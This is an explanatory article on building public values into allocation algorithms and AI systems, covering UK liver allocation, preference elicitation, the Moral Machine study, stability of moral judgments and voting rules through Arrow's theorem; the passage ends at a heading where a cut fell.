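# Aggregating societal preferences into algorithmic decision-making and governance

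## What it means to build a public's values into an algorithm

Hospitals, charities and technology companies increasingly use algorithms for decisions that people disagree about morally, such as who gets a donated organ, where surplus food goes and how a chatbot answers a contested question. Aggregating societal preferences means trying to base these algorithms on the views of the people affected by them, not only those of the people who write the code. It draws on moral philosophy, machine learning and, above all, social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the study of collective decision procedures. The UK's system for allocating donated livers shows what this involves.

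### Who gets the next liver

In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, began using a national computer score to decide who is offered a liver. The aim, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, was to gain more years of life from the livers available and to cut deaths on the waiting list. When a liver comes from a donor who died of a brain injury, a program computes a Transplant Benefit Score for most adults on the list, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.

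The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that the NHS considered three goals for the scheme: need, utility and benefit. Under need, each liver would go to the sickest patient. Under utility, it would go to the patient likely to live longest after the operation, which tends to favour people who are less ill. Under benefit, it would go to the patient whose life it would extend the most. The NHS chose benefit. Many people would add a fourth rule, that whoever has waited longest goes next. The invented patients below show how these rules can favour different people.

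| Patient | Expected years alive, of the next five, without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain | Years waited | Rule that puts this patient first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | Need |
| B | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | Benefit |
| C | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Utility |
| D | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | Longest wait |

Better medicine or better statistics would improve the numbers in the table, but they wouldn't show which column to sort by, and the designer has to choose one. A lottery also involves a value choice, since equal chances for everyone is a moral position that some patients hold and others reject. Leaving the decision to doctors makes the value choice harder to see but doesn't remove it. The UK does this with livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, roughly the other half of the supply. Staff at the nearest transplant centre decide who gets them.

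Some of these choices look purely technical, such as counting only the next five years in the score. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often affects young adults. In its *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations explain that the designers lacked longer-term data at the outset, and object that the five-year cap underestimates how much younger people gain from a transplant. Suppose patient B is 64, patient C is 30, and the score counts twenty years instead of five. B might live 10 of those years with the liver and 1 without it, a gain of 9. C might live 17 with it and 4 without, a gain of 13. C now ranks ahead of B, though neither patient's health has changed.

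*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) describes how the NHS came to allocate livers by benefit. Analysts fitted one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after transplant, then simulated who would have received each liver under either model alone and under the two combined. Judged by deaths on the list and patients' years of life, the combined score came out best. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the list fell and survival after transplant did not worsen. This is decent evidence that the score achieves what its designers wanted, but it can't show that they wanted the right thing, because deaths and life-years were the measures from the start. The patient organisations accept that fewer people now die waiting. They object that some groups wait much longer than others, so ill that they describe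 themselves as existing rather than living, and that the score leaves out quality of life.

Waiting time raises a similar problem. The British Liver Trust reports that the scheme mostly ignores waiting time because research found that it doesn't help with need, utility or benefit. That is a weak reason to someone who thinks a long wait creates a claim of its own.

The UK is now revising its approach. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft of an official review, welcomed recommendations to build a score on need and quality of life, stop using age as an unadjusted variable, and create an appeals process. That December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the reviewers had finished and that implementation would come next.

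### Preference, judgment, interest and value

A designer who consults the public has to know whether to ask about interests, preferences, moral judgments or values. A person's interest is what makes her life go better, whether or not she wants it. A preference is what she wants, or would pick over the alternatives. A moral judgment is her view of what ought to happen in a particular case, even if she has nothing at stake. A value is the more general standard behind such judgments, for example that the sickest should come first. Gabriel (2020) makes similar distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* and treats preferences, interests and values as different targets for an AI system.

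Patients' own words show how far their interests and wants can diverge from their judgments about who should get an organ. *An Empirically Informed Analysis of the Ethical Issues Surrounding Split Liver Transplantation* quotes a 55-year-old liver patient, with seven grandchildren, who would rather a child's life was saved. Gibbons, Cinnirella and colleagues (2017), in *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*, interviewed 36 people in the UK who had received a kidney or were waiting for one. A 66-year-old woman said that if either she or a young person in the next bed could have a kidney, she would give it to the young person. A transplant was in her interest, and presumably she had wanted the one she got, but she thought the young person should have the kidney. For other patients, interests, wants and judgments agreed. A middle-aged man on the waiting list thought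 everybody should have an equal chance, and pointed out that people at his stage of life have families too and still want theirs.

*Interpretative Phenomenological Study Exploring Why People With Kidney Failure Say ‘No’* (Jones, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 30 people who had turned down a kidney transplant. Twelve of them felt that younger people were more deserving of one. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because many of the 30 also felt well on dialysis or feared the operation. Deferring to younger people may be a moral view, or a comfortable reason for a choice they would have made anyway. Most of the people kidney teams approached declined to take part, so the interviews show that some patients hold this view but cannot show how common it is.

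Gabriel explains why none of the obvious inputs is enough alone. People prefer things that harm them, and they have preferences about how others live, some of them malicious. People with few prospects also learn to want less, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. One woman in the study by Jones and colleagues is close to a textbook case of this. Nurses had made her feel that her diabetes was her own fault, and she concluded that she didn't deserve a transplant. A survey could easily record that as a considered vote against treating people like her. Correcting for missing information and bad reasoning removes some mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want something cruel.

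Relying on interests avoids much of this, since most people agree on the basics of a good life. But it doesn't settle who should get the liver, because all four patients in the table have an interest in the same organ. Ranking their claims requires a value judgment, and people hold different values. Gabriel therefore sees the central task as finding a fair way to choose principles when people will continue to disagree.

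What combining people's answers can achieve also depends on whether those answers are judgments or preferences. If they are judgments on a question that has a right answer, a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet proved this in the 18th century for jurors who judge independently and are each right more often than not. In *Social Choice for Moral AI*, Conitzer raises the hope that voting may likewise correct individuals' errors when a system learns ethics from many people. Preferences have no such errors to correct, so combining them only weighs people's wishes against each other. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have the kind of right answers Condorcet's proof requires, and even if they do, the proof does not apply when most people share a prejudice.

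### From asking people to giving the answer authority

Everyone who builds a public's values into an algorithm takes the same five steps, knowingly or not. They decide whose values count, ask those people, combine the answers, write the result into the system and give it authority.

The liver review sought the views of patients, families, the public, doctors and nurses. People who will need a liver in ten years also have a stake, but a survey of current patients cannot reach them. In the US, Valapour and colleagues describe a score for donated lungs whose weights can be adjusted to reflect the "collective ethos" of the lung transplant community, a much narrower group than the public that donates the lungs.

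Elicitation, the collection of people's preferences or moral judgments through questions, comparisons, ratings or discussion, is harder than it looks. Gibbons and colleagues first let their interviewees talk freely, so as not to influence them, and then had them rate thirteen factors from 0 to 10. The claims of parents with dependent children came up repeatedly in conversation, but the number of children ranked eleventh of the thirteen factors in the ratings.

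Combining the answers then requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns a preference profile (every person's ranking of the options) into one collective ranking or choice. With ratings, the simplest counterpart is the mean. Among the kidney patients, tissue matching averaged 8.66, the likelihood of dying without a transplant 8.30 and waiting time 6.59. The number of children averaged 6.24, but individual ratings ranged from 0 to 10, so the mean is a compromise that perhaps few of the 36 would have defended. Eight participants thought it unfair to give anyone priority for personal characteristics. Averaging cannot preserve that refusal and reduces it to a somewhat lower weight.

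Next, the result has to become something a computer can run, and values can get lost for practical reasons. PSC Support agrees with the UK reviewers that doctors lack a validated tool for measuring quality of life in this setting, so there is no number to enter for the consideration that patients press hardest. Formulas also require more precision than people's opinions have. OPTN (2020), the US national transplant network, calculated that an earlier US lung score counted one day less of expected survival on the waiting list as much as two extra days after transplant. The responsible committee's answers in a structured comparison exercise implied a rate of 2.8. The choice between 2 and 2.8 can change who gets a lung, but hardly anyone has a view on which is right.

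The last issue is authority. Patients could advise the liver review, but senior managers at NHS Blood and Transplant make the final decision. That arrangement may be proper, but this depends on its legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if the people who made it had the right to impose it, and a rule can be fair without being legitimate.

Once a system is running, its values sit in it in one or more of four forms:

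- A fixed rule applies a single principle to every case, as when the UK orders its most urgent liver patients by waiting time, an arrangement that *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* sets out.
- Numerical weights let several considerations count at once, as in the revised US lung score, where HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists 23.6% of the points for expected survival on the waiting list and the same share for survival after transplant.
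- A model trained on judgments learns from people's answers to sample cases and predicts their answers to new ones, as in work that Conitzer describes, which used online workers' judgments about patient profiles to break ties in a kidney exchange.
- Written principles put the standard into ordinary language, and developers then train a system such as a chatbot to follow it.

### Two ways to arrive at a rule

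A divided public can arrive at a single rule by combining people's actual preferences through a vote, an average or a model that stands in for the voters. The method's main attraction is that the preferences come from real people, but those people answer knowing their own circumstances, which can affect their preferences. One woman told Gibbons and colleagues that she might once have favoured priority for the young, but that since her father's death she would have argued for his right to an equal opportunity.

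The alternative is to ask what rule people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will hold under it. Someone choosing a rule for allocating livers would know that patients like A, B, C and D exist, but not which of them she will turn out to be, so she could not favour the young because she is young. The veil does less about prejudice. A few of the kidney patients thought that people who abuse drugs or alcohol should get lower priority, and a person could still hold that view behind the veil unless its conditions rule it out. Nobody actually chooses from that position, so the result is hypothetical consent, which is agreement that people would give under stated conditions but have not given. Somebody else has to work out what they would have agreed to.

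In 1785 Condorcet argued for settling choices by majority votes between pairs of options, though he saw that a majority could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended a points system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the American economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet five conditions that each seem reasonable. Sen took this to mean that rankings carry too little information, and that social decisions also need facts such as how well off people are. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi asked what an impartial person would choose with an equal chance of being anyone. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, central to *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, but the two reached opposing conclusions about which rule people would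 pick. Machine learning entered this work in 2017, when Conitzer and colleagues proposed inferring many people's moral values from their answers and combining the resulting models' choices by vote. Noothigattu and colleagues soon set out a full procedure, which collects comparisons from voters, learns a model of each voter, merges the models into one, and applies a voting rule to its predictions whenever a new dilemma comes up.

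## Whose judgments are collected, and how

Noothigattu and colleagues' procedure starts by collecting comparisons from voters, after somebody has already decided who the voters are and what they will compare. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that because of such decisions a society has many aggregate views, rather than one for a machine to discover. Which view results depends on standing (whose views count), measurement (how designers find out what those people think) and aggregation (how designers combine the answers). Designers can't leave these decisions to the public, because a vote on who may vote already needs voters. Baum points out that women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

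Standing and measurement can both affect how fast a self-driving car learns to drive. If the car learns only from its passengers, it may well drive fast, exposing everyone else to the pollution. If a passenger is an environmentalist who speeds, the car will learn to drive fast from recordings of her driving, but slowly from her answers about how cars ought to drive. Baum illustrates aggregation with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. The people who wrote to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Giving each person an equal say might have produced a more civil chatbot.

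### Who counts

Children are the least difficult of the hard cases. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and they are barred from voting on the grounds that they can't yet make reasoned judgments. Baum thinks excluding them may do little harm where parents have a say, since parents invest heavily in their children. But young people's opinions can differ from their elders'. For instance, they tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, which would matter for a chatbot on social media.

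A government normally consults only its own public, even on matters that affect people in other countries, such as car emissions, which warm the climate everywhere. A survey could include those people, and their answers could change the result, because moral views differ between countries, as the Moral Machine data below show.

Nobody can survey future people, and present people tend to value them less than they value themselves. The economist Stephen Marglin treated it as an axiom in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its current members. Future people could vastly outnumber present ones, so a designer who gives each of them an equal say in effect hands the decision to whoever speaks for them. Animals also need someone to speak for them, because researchers can watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain but have to guess what either implies about how a farm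 robot should treat the cow.

Designers can consider the interests of those whose views they cannot collect. A cow has no opinion on farm policy, but it can suffer, and a designer can limit the suffering that a robot may cause it. That limit is somebody's value judgment, not the result of a consultation. Baum comes close to this position, arguing that whether a system counts future people at all can matter more than whether it counts them as voters or includes their welfare in a fixed formula.

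Baum's argument shows that designers who consult the public still have to make ethical decisions, although some like consultation because it seems to spare them from doing so. Consultation still has a point because, as Baum concedes, a designer who consults people imposes less on them than one who doesn't.

### What a question can reveal

Even after designers have decided whose judgments to collect, how they ask can greatly change the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future relative to the present, in which the implied discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. A rate of −6% means that a benefit counts for more the later it comes, while an infinite rate means that future benefits count for nothing. Some of this spread arose because the studies asked about different goods, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from the method.

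Research on moral AI mostly uses pairwise cases, such as two patients and one kidney. The format is easy to understand, and it makes people face a trade-off that they could dodge in conversation. Analysts then often fit a Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a person gives each patient a score, which is a weighted sum of features such as years of life gained, and that the gap between the scores sets the odds of her choice:

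ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = score of A − score of B

Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 per year of life gained and 0.4 per dependent. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, but B has two more dependents. A's score is higher by 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the model predicts that she picks A about 55% of the time. Her choices show that she values one dependent as much as four years of life, but they don't show how much she cares about either. If both weights were twice as large, that ratio would be the same and she would pick A about 60% of the time. She would be choosing more consistently but wouldn't necessarily care more, since even someone who picks A every time may just be following a rule of thumb rather than a deep conviction.

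Ratings, like those Gibbons and colleagues collected, let people report directly how strong their preferences are. But one person's 8 out of 10 may be another's 5, and people can rate everything highly without giving anything up.

Designers can also ask about principles or policies. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), Johnston, Vossler and colleagues had online workers compare policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. Such comparisons are closer to what a government has to decide, though people may endorse a policy without noticing whom it would exclude. Free-text answers and interviews bring out people's reasons and considerations the designers hadn't thought to list, but someone has to convert the answers into numbers, and that person's interpretation affects the result.

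A simple head count ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Baum quotes, suggested that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled one held by 60%. Weighing preferences this way would require comparing their strength between people, and some people refuse trade-offs altogether. For example, one person might think that heavy pollution is always wrong, while another thinks it is always wrong to restrict how people drive. Their opposing preferences could both measure as infinitely strong.

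### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 an MIT-led team launched the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The player decides whether the car stays on course or swerves, and either choice kills somebody. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

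Players saw 13 dilemmas per session, with one to five characters on each side. Across the dilemmas, the software varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- legal crossing or jaywalking
- staying on course or swerving

This let the researchers estimate how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared. Players spared young characters roughly three times in four, a probability 0.49 higher than for old characters. They also strongly favoured humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker but clear preferences for women over men and for executives over homeless people.

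Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the largely Latin American Southern cluster. Players in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally.

The players were self-selected visitors to a viral website. The researchers defended the data by noting that the answers tracked known cultural differences between countries and by reporting a reweighting check. They still warned policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what societies want.

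The results clashed with official policy in Germany, where an ethics commission had proposed in 2017 to prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. Johnston and colleagues took this clash as a strong reason to consult the public. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that facts about what people prefer, however many, cannot show what is right, especially when the preferences may rest on prejudice. *What should AI see?* (2022) adds that following each region's intuitions risks moral relativism, while following the majority's can systematically discriminate against vulnerable minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how minorities fare when an algorithm averages such answers.

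Awad told Valley News that policymakers need not cater to the public's preferences, but should expect a reaction if a car gives a child no special treatment. Used this way, the survey predicts public anger, which is useful and fairly uncontroversial. But the original paper also looks forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences". *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises later work for moving in that direction by proposing to settle dilemmas through aggregated opinion, which uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts.

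*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) raised a separate objection, arguing that the game's format had created the apparent preference for unequal treatment. Players had to kill one side or the other and, as Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* explains, could not ask for equal treatment. Many people choose equal treatment when they can. The survey team replied that players could also set a slider for each factor, with a midpoint for treating both sides equally, so the site had in essence used its critics' method too.

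Both kinds of answer may be sincere. Someone can want a rule that ignores age and still save the child when a game requires a choice. A regulator writing a general rule has good reason to give more weight to the preference for ignoring age. But Paulo and Bigman note that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways. For example, a coin toss and a policy of never swerving both ignore age, but they can result in different people being killed.

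Researchers have since presented the same dilemmas to chatbots. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the warning that a format without a neutral option may exaggerate some preferences.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

Most surveys of this kind ask each question once, which assumes that people would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by having people choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, six of which were repeated in every session in a different order. They analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

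When nearly everyone agreed on a case, individuals also gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. In controversial cases, they departed from it around 10–18% of the time. All but 5 of the 52 participants changed their answer to a repeated case at least once. Haste doesn't seem to explain these changes, because in the controversial cases people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. They changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

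Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible cases, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the modelling, since models fitted to a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6% of cases. The samples were small and mostly American. The participants also had no stake in the outcome, so patients or doctors might be more consistent.

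Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that answers changed 6–20% of the time. Some participants seemed to have simplified their approach by using fewer factors, while others varied more or less at random. If someone was tired, it makes sense to average her answers, but if she changed her mind on reflection, a designer should keep the latest one. It is often impossible to tell from the choices alone which of these happened.

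Interviews can show how people reach their judgments. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, had 20 Americans talk through three pairs of kidney patients. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One counted only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because the suffering seemed enormous either way. Some ignored waiting time until it reached the five to ten years that patients on dialysis typically live. A simple Bradley–Terry score adds the same amount for every extra dependent or year, so it can't represent either rule.

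Participants also gave the same answer for different reasons. Of the 20 interviewed, some favoured patients with long waits because they took waiting as a sign of urgency, others because of the years spent suffering, and others because they thought queues were fair. A better medical measure of urgency would make waiting time redundant for the first group but not for those who valued queues as fair. Four participants changed their opinions as they talked. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Many liked weighting factors, but could say only which mattered more, not by how much. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is, but they show that the usual model leaves out distinctions people care about.

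Asking a language model what people think would be much cheaper than surveying them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared human answers with those of models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Across 14 cases, 17.31% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% for the models. Comparing many people with repeated runs of one model is reasonable because a hospital that relied on a model would query the same system again and again. Many models also gave more weight to a patient's drinking than to age, while people did the reverse.

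When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as an option, people chose it far more often than the models did. Further training on 3,960 human decisions raised one model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 58% to 77%. The models also gave more undecided answers after training, but more than 60% of these came where the human had made a choice. On this evidence, surveying those models instead of people would have hidden much of the disagreement a survey is meant to find.

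### Manipulating the public before it answers

Voters can sway a result by misreporting their preferences, but designers can also bias it before the vote. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how designers can count only the groups likely to agree with them or write loaded questions. More subtly, because there are several defensible ways to decide whose views count and how to measure them, designers can work out which one gives the result they want and then defend it on principle.

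Outsiders can change the population whose views are collected. In the extreme case, somebody kills everyone who disagrees with them, so a system that follows the views of all living people adopts the killer's values. Baum argues that past genocides already bias any such system. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations, and without genocide they would make up a much larger share of humanity. Milder methods include telling opponents the wrong polling day and spreading disinformation. If AI systems ever counted as voters, somebody could win by making copies of them. These examples come mainly from elections and history, because few AI systems that aggregate values were in use in 2024.

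Some influence on people's values is welcome, such as ethics teaching and honest argument. Distinguishing it from propaganda requires a standard, and Baum argues that this standard can't come from the public's aggregate values, because it helps determine what those values are. Designers can at least publish their rules on whose judgments count and what to ask before they see any answers. This makes it harder to pick rules that produce the result they want, though it doesn't address propaganda.

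### Checks on the answers

Repeating questions is the most direct check on whether people answer consistently. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session can be enough when the answer is clear, but recommend asking again on different days when the stakes are high and the cases are close. In one of their cases, patient A received 52.9% of all choices, but individuals departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time, so the result is only weak support for choosing A.

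Rewording a question shows how much the answers depend on its format. If people favor the young when forced to choose, but much less when they can ask for equal treatment, a designer shouldn't use the forced choices to justify building that preference into an algorithm.

An "undecided" option keeps hesitant people from being counted as firm supporters of one side. Offering several versions of it works better, because people may hesitate for different reasons. Dickerson and colleagues offered language models "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but the models still rarely chose any of these. A person who sees the two claims as equal might welcome a lottery, while one who lacks information might want a better description of the patients.

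Reweighting corrects a sample that doesn't match the population. Suppose men make up 70% of a sample and 50% of the public. Each man's answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, about 0.71, and each woman's gets 0.5/0.3, about 1.67. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women favour a rule, reweighting lowers its measured support from 54% to 50%. The correction needs some answers from each group and assumes that the women who answered resemble those who didn't. It also works only for traits that the survey recorded, and only 492,921 of the Moral Machine's players filled in its questions about themselves.

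## Voting rules and their limits

People would disagree even if every survey answer were sincere and stable, so the designer needs a rule for combining their answers. Choosing a rule is fairly easy when there are two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method that handles any set of votes, treats all voters and both options alike, and always responds in the right direction when somebody changes their vote. With three or more options, sensible rules can pick different winners from the same votes.

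### One set of votes, three winners

Suppose 100 people rank three policies for offering donated livers. Policy A gives younger patients no priority, C gives them some, and B gives them a lot.

- 40 people rank the policies A, C, B.
- 35 people rank them B, C, A.
- 25 people rank them C, B, A.

Plurality voting counts only first choices. If A gets 40 votes, B gets 35 and C gets 25, A wins even if the other 60 voters rank it last.

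Instant runoff, also known as ranked-choice voting, removes the option with the fewest first choices, transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice, and repeats until one option has a majority. Here it removes C, whose 25 votes go to B, and B beats A by 60 to 40.

The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. C wins:

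| Policy | Points from the 40 | Points from the 35 | Points from the 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 0 | 70 | 25 | 95 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 50 | 125 |

C also wins if people vote on two policies at a time. It beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Instant runoff eliminated C before it could be compared with A or B alone. In a primer for the Center for Effective Government, the economist Eric Maskin argues that head-to-head voting is better than plurality, runoff and ranked-choice voting, partly because it respects the will of the majority.

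Borda and Condorcet agree on C, but their methods can conflict. If 51 people rank three options A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A, then A wins every head-to-head vote, while B wins the Borda count by 149 points to 102. The argument for A is that a majority ranked it first, and the argument for B is that nobody ranked it last, while 49 people ranked A last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes a similar split and finds good arguments for both winners.

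A practical weakness of the Borda rule is that its result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a near copy of B to the liver policies, and everybody ranks it just below B. With four options, a first place is worth three points, and B wins with 195 points to C's 190, even though C still beats B by 65 to 35 head to head. Whoever writes the list can therefore change the winner even if everyone's opinions stay the same.

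Condorcet's approach has a different weakness. Two hospitals' patients may separately choose the same policy, yet choose another when their votes are combined. This cannot happen under the Borda rule, but *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a proof that it can happen under any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner and doesn't use lotteries.

### When majorities go in a circle

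Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three equal groups rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each majority is two-thirds, so whichever option the designer picks, two-thirds of people would prefer one particular alternative.

Such cycles seem to be uncommon in elections. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that cycles may occur but are probably not widespread. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. In simulations with 15 voters and a standard model of political opinion, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% of the time with 50. An algorithm that chooses among many options may therefore encounter cycles more often than a presidential election does.

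A maximal lottery resolves a cycle by choosing an option at random, with probabilities based on majority margins. The majority margin of one option over another is the share of voters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A lottery over the options is maximal if its expected majority margin against every option, and so against every other lottery, is zero or more. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes a maximal lottery as a randomised analogue of a Condorcet winner.

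In the cycle, every winning margin is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of drawing each option.

- Against A, drawing C gains a third and drawing B loses a third, so the expected margin is (c − b)/3. This requires c to be at least b.
- Against B, the expected margin is (a − c)/3, so a must be at least c.
- Against C, it is (b − a)/3, so b must be at least a.

All three conditions can hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each option gets one-third. In the example with 100 people, the maximal lottery picks C with certainty, because a Condorcet winner always gets a probability of 1.

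Brandl and colleagues proved that, within a broad class of methods, only maximal lotteries pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and avoid both weaknesses above. Under maximal lotteries, two groups that choose the same lottery separately also choose it when they vote together, and adding variants of one option doesn't change the other options' chances.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a collective ranking without problems like these. He set five conditions:

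- The rule works for any rankings that people submit.
- It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

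Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings can meet all five of these conditions: (1) it works for any set of individual rankings, (2) it always produces a complete and consistent collective ranking, (3) it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, (4) its ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and (5) no single person always determines the result. Head-to-head majority voting fails only the second condition, because it can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Borda rule, which gives options points for their position in each person's ranking, fails the fourth, because moving a third option in people's rankings can change the collective order of the other two.

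The proof shows that any rule meeting the first four conditions has a dictator. A group is decisive over two options if its preference prevails even when everyone else disagrees. Suppose a group is decisive for A over B, its members rank the options A, B, C, and everyone else puts B above both A and C. The collective ranking puts A above B because the group is decisive, and B above C because everyone agrees. It must therefore put A above C, however the people outside the group rank those two. Repeating this step with other options shows that a group decisive over one pair is decisive over every pair.

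Any decisive group of more than one person then contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts and, as in the cycle, the first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and everyone outside the group C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts B above A, the second part has prevailed alone, since nobody else prefers B to A. If it doesn't, A is at least level with B and therefore above C, so the first part has prevailed alone, since nobody else prefers A to C. Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Everyone together is decisive by the third condition, so starting there and repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person.

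Livson and Prokopenko (2025) show in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that if a voting rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on cycles, some set of votes will produce a cycle through every available option.

### Ways around the theorem

One solution is to drop the first condition, because people's actual rankings often have structure. The three liver policies lie on a line from no priority for the young (A) through some (C) to a lot (B). Each of the 100 people has a favourite and likes the other policies less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when preferences have this single-peaked shape, majorities cannot cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. Here 40 people favour A, 25 favour C and 35 favour B, so the middle voter favours C and C wins.

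In the cycle, the group that ranks the options A, B, C doesn't fit the pattern, because it prefers both extremes to the compromise. Opinions can also stop fitting on a line when a second issue arises, such as how to treat patients who drink. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the same solution to ranking AI models on several benchmarks, treating the benchmarks as voters. A designer who already has the rankings can check them for cycles, but one who must fix a rule in advance cannot count on people's views fitting the pattern.

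Another option is to drop independence, as the Borda rule does. Suppose the 35 people who rank the policies B, C, A come to prefer A to C. The Borda scores become 115 for A, 95 for B and 90 for C. B has overtaken C, although nobody has changed how they rank B relative to C.

Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that this sensitivity can be a virtue. Independence prevents a rule from considering how strongly people feel. If a voter ranks several options between B and C, that is some evidence of a strong preference between the two. Maskin replaces independence with a weaker condition that allows such evidence to count, and proves that only the Borda rule satisfies both this condition and several other common requirements. The proof assumes infinitely many voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*,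 extend it to finite electorates by adding a further condition. The evidence of strength is weak, however, because the number of options between B and C depends on who wrote the list. For example, adding the near copy of B gave B more points even though no one felt more strongly about B.

Lotteries do not require a definite ranking, but *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) points out that they can behave oddly when an option is added. If A and B are the only options and two-thirds of people prefer A, the maximal lottery never picks B. Adding C to create the cycle raises B's chance from zero to one-third. Brandl and colleagues think lotteries are more acceptable for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch, than for electing a president. An allocation system makes thousands of decisions, but a patient may face only one, so good and bad luck would not even out for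 her.

The last way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect more than rankings. Arrow doubted that one person's strength of preference could be compared with another's. Sen showed that even if we measure how strongly each person feels, the impossibility remains unless the measurements are comparable between people. If they are, rules such as picking the option with the highest total welfare can meet all of Arrow's conditions. Voters could also grade the options, and the option with the highest median grade would win. But grades, like ratings out of 10, would have to mean the same thing to everybody.

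### Reasons to misreport

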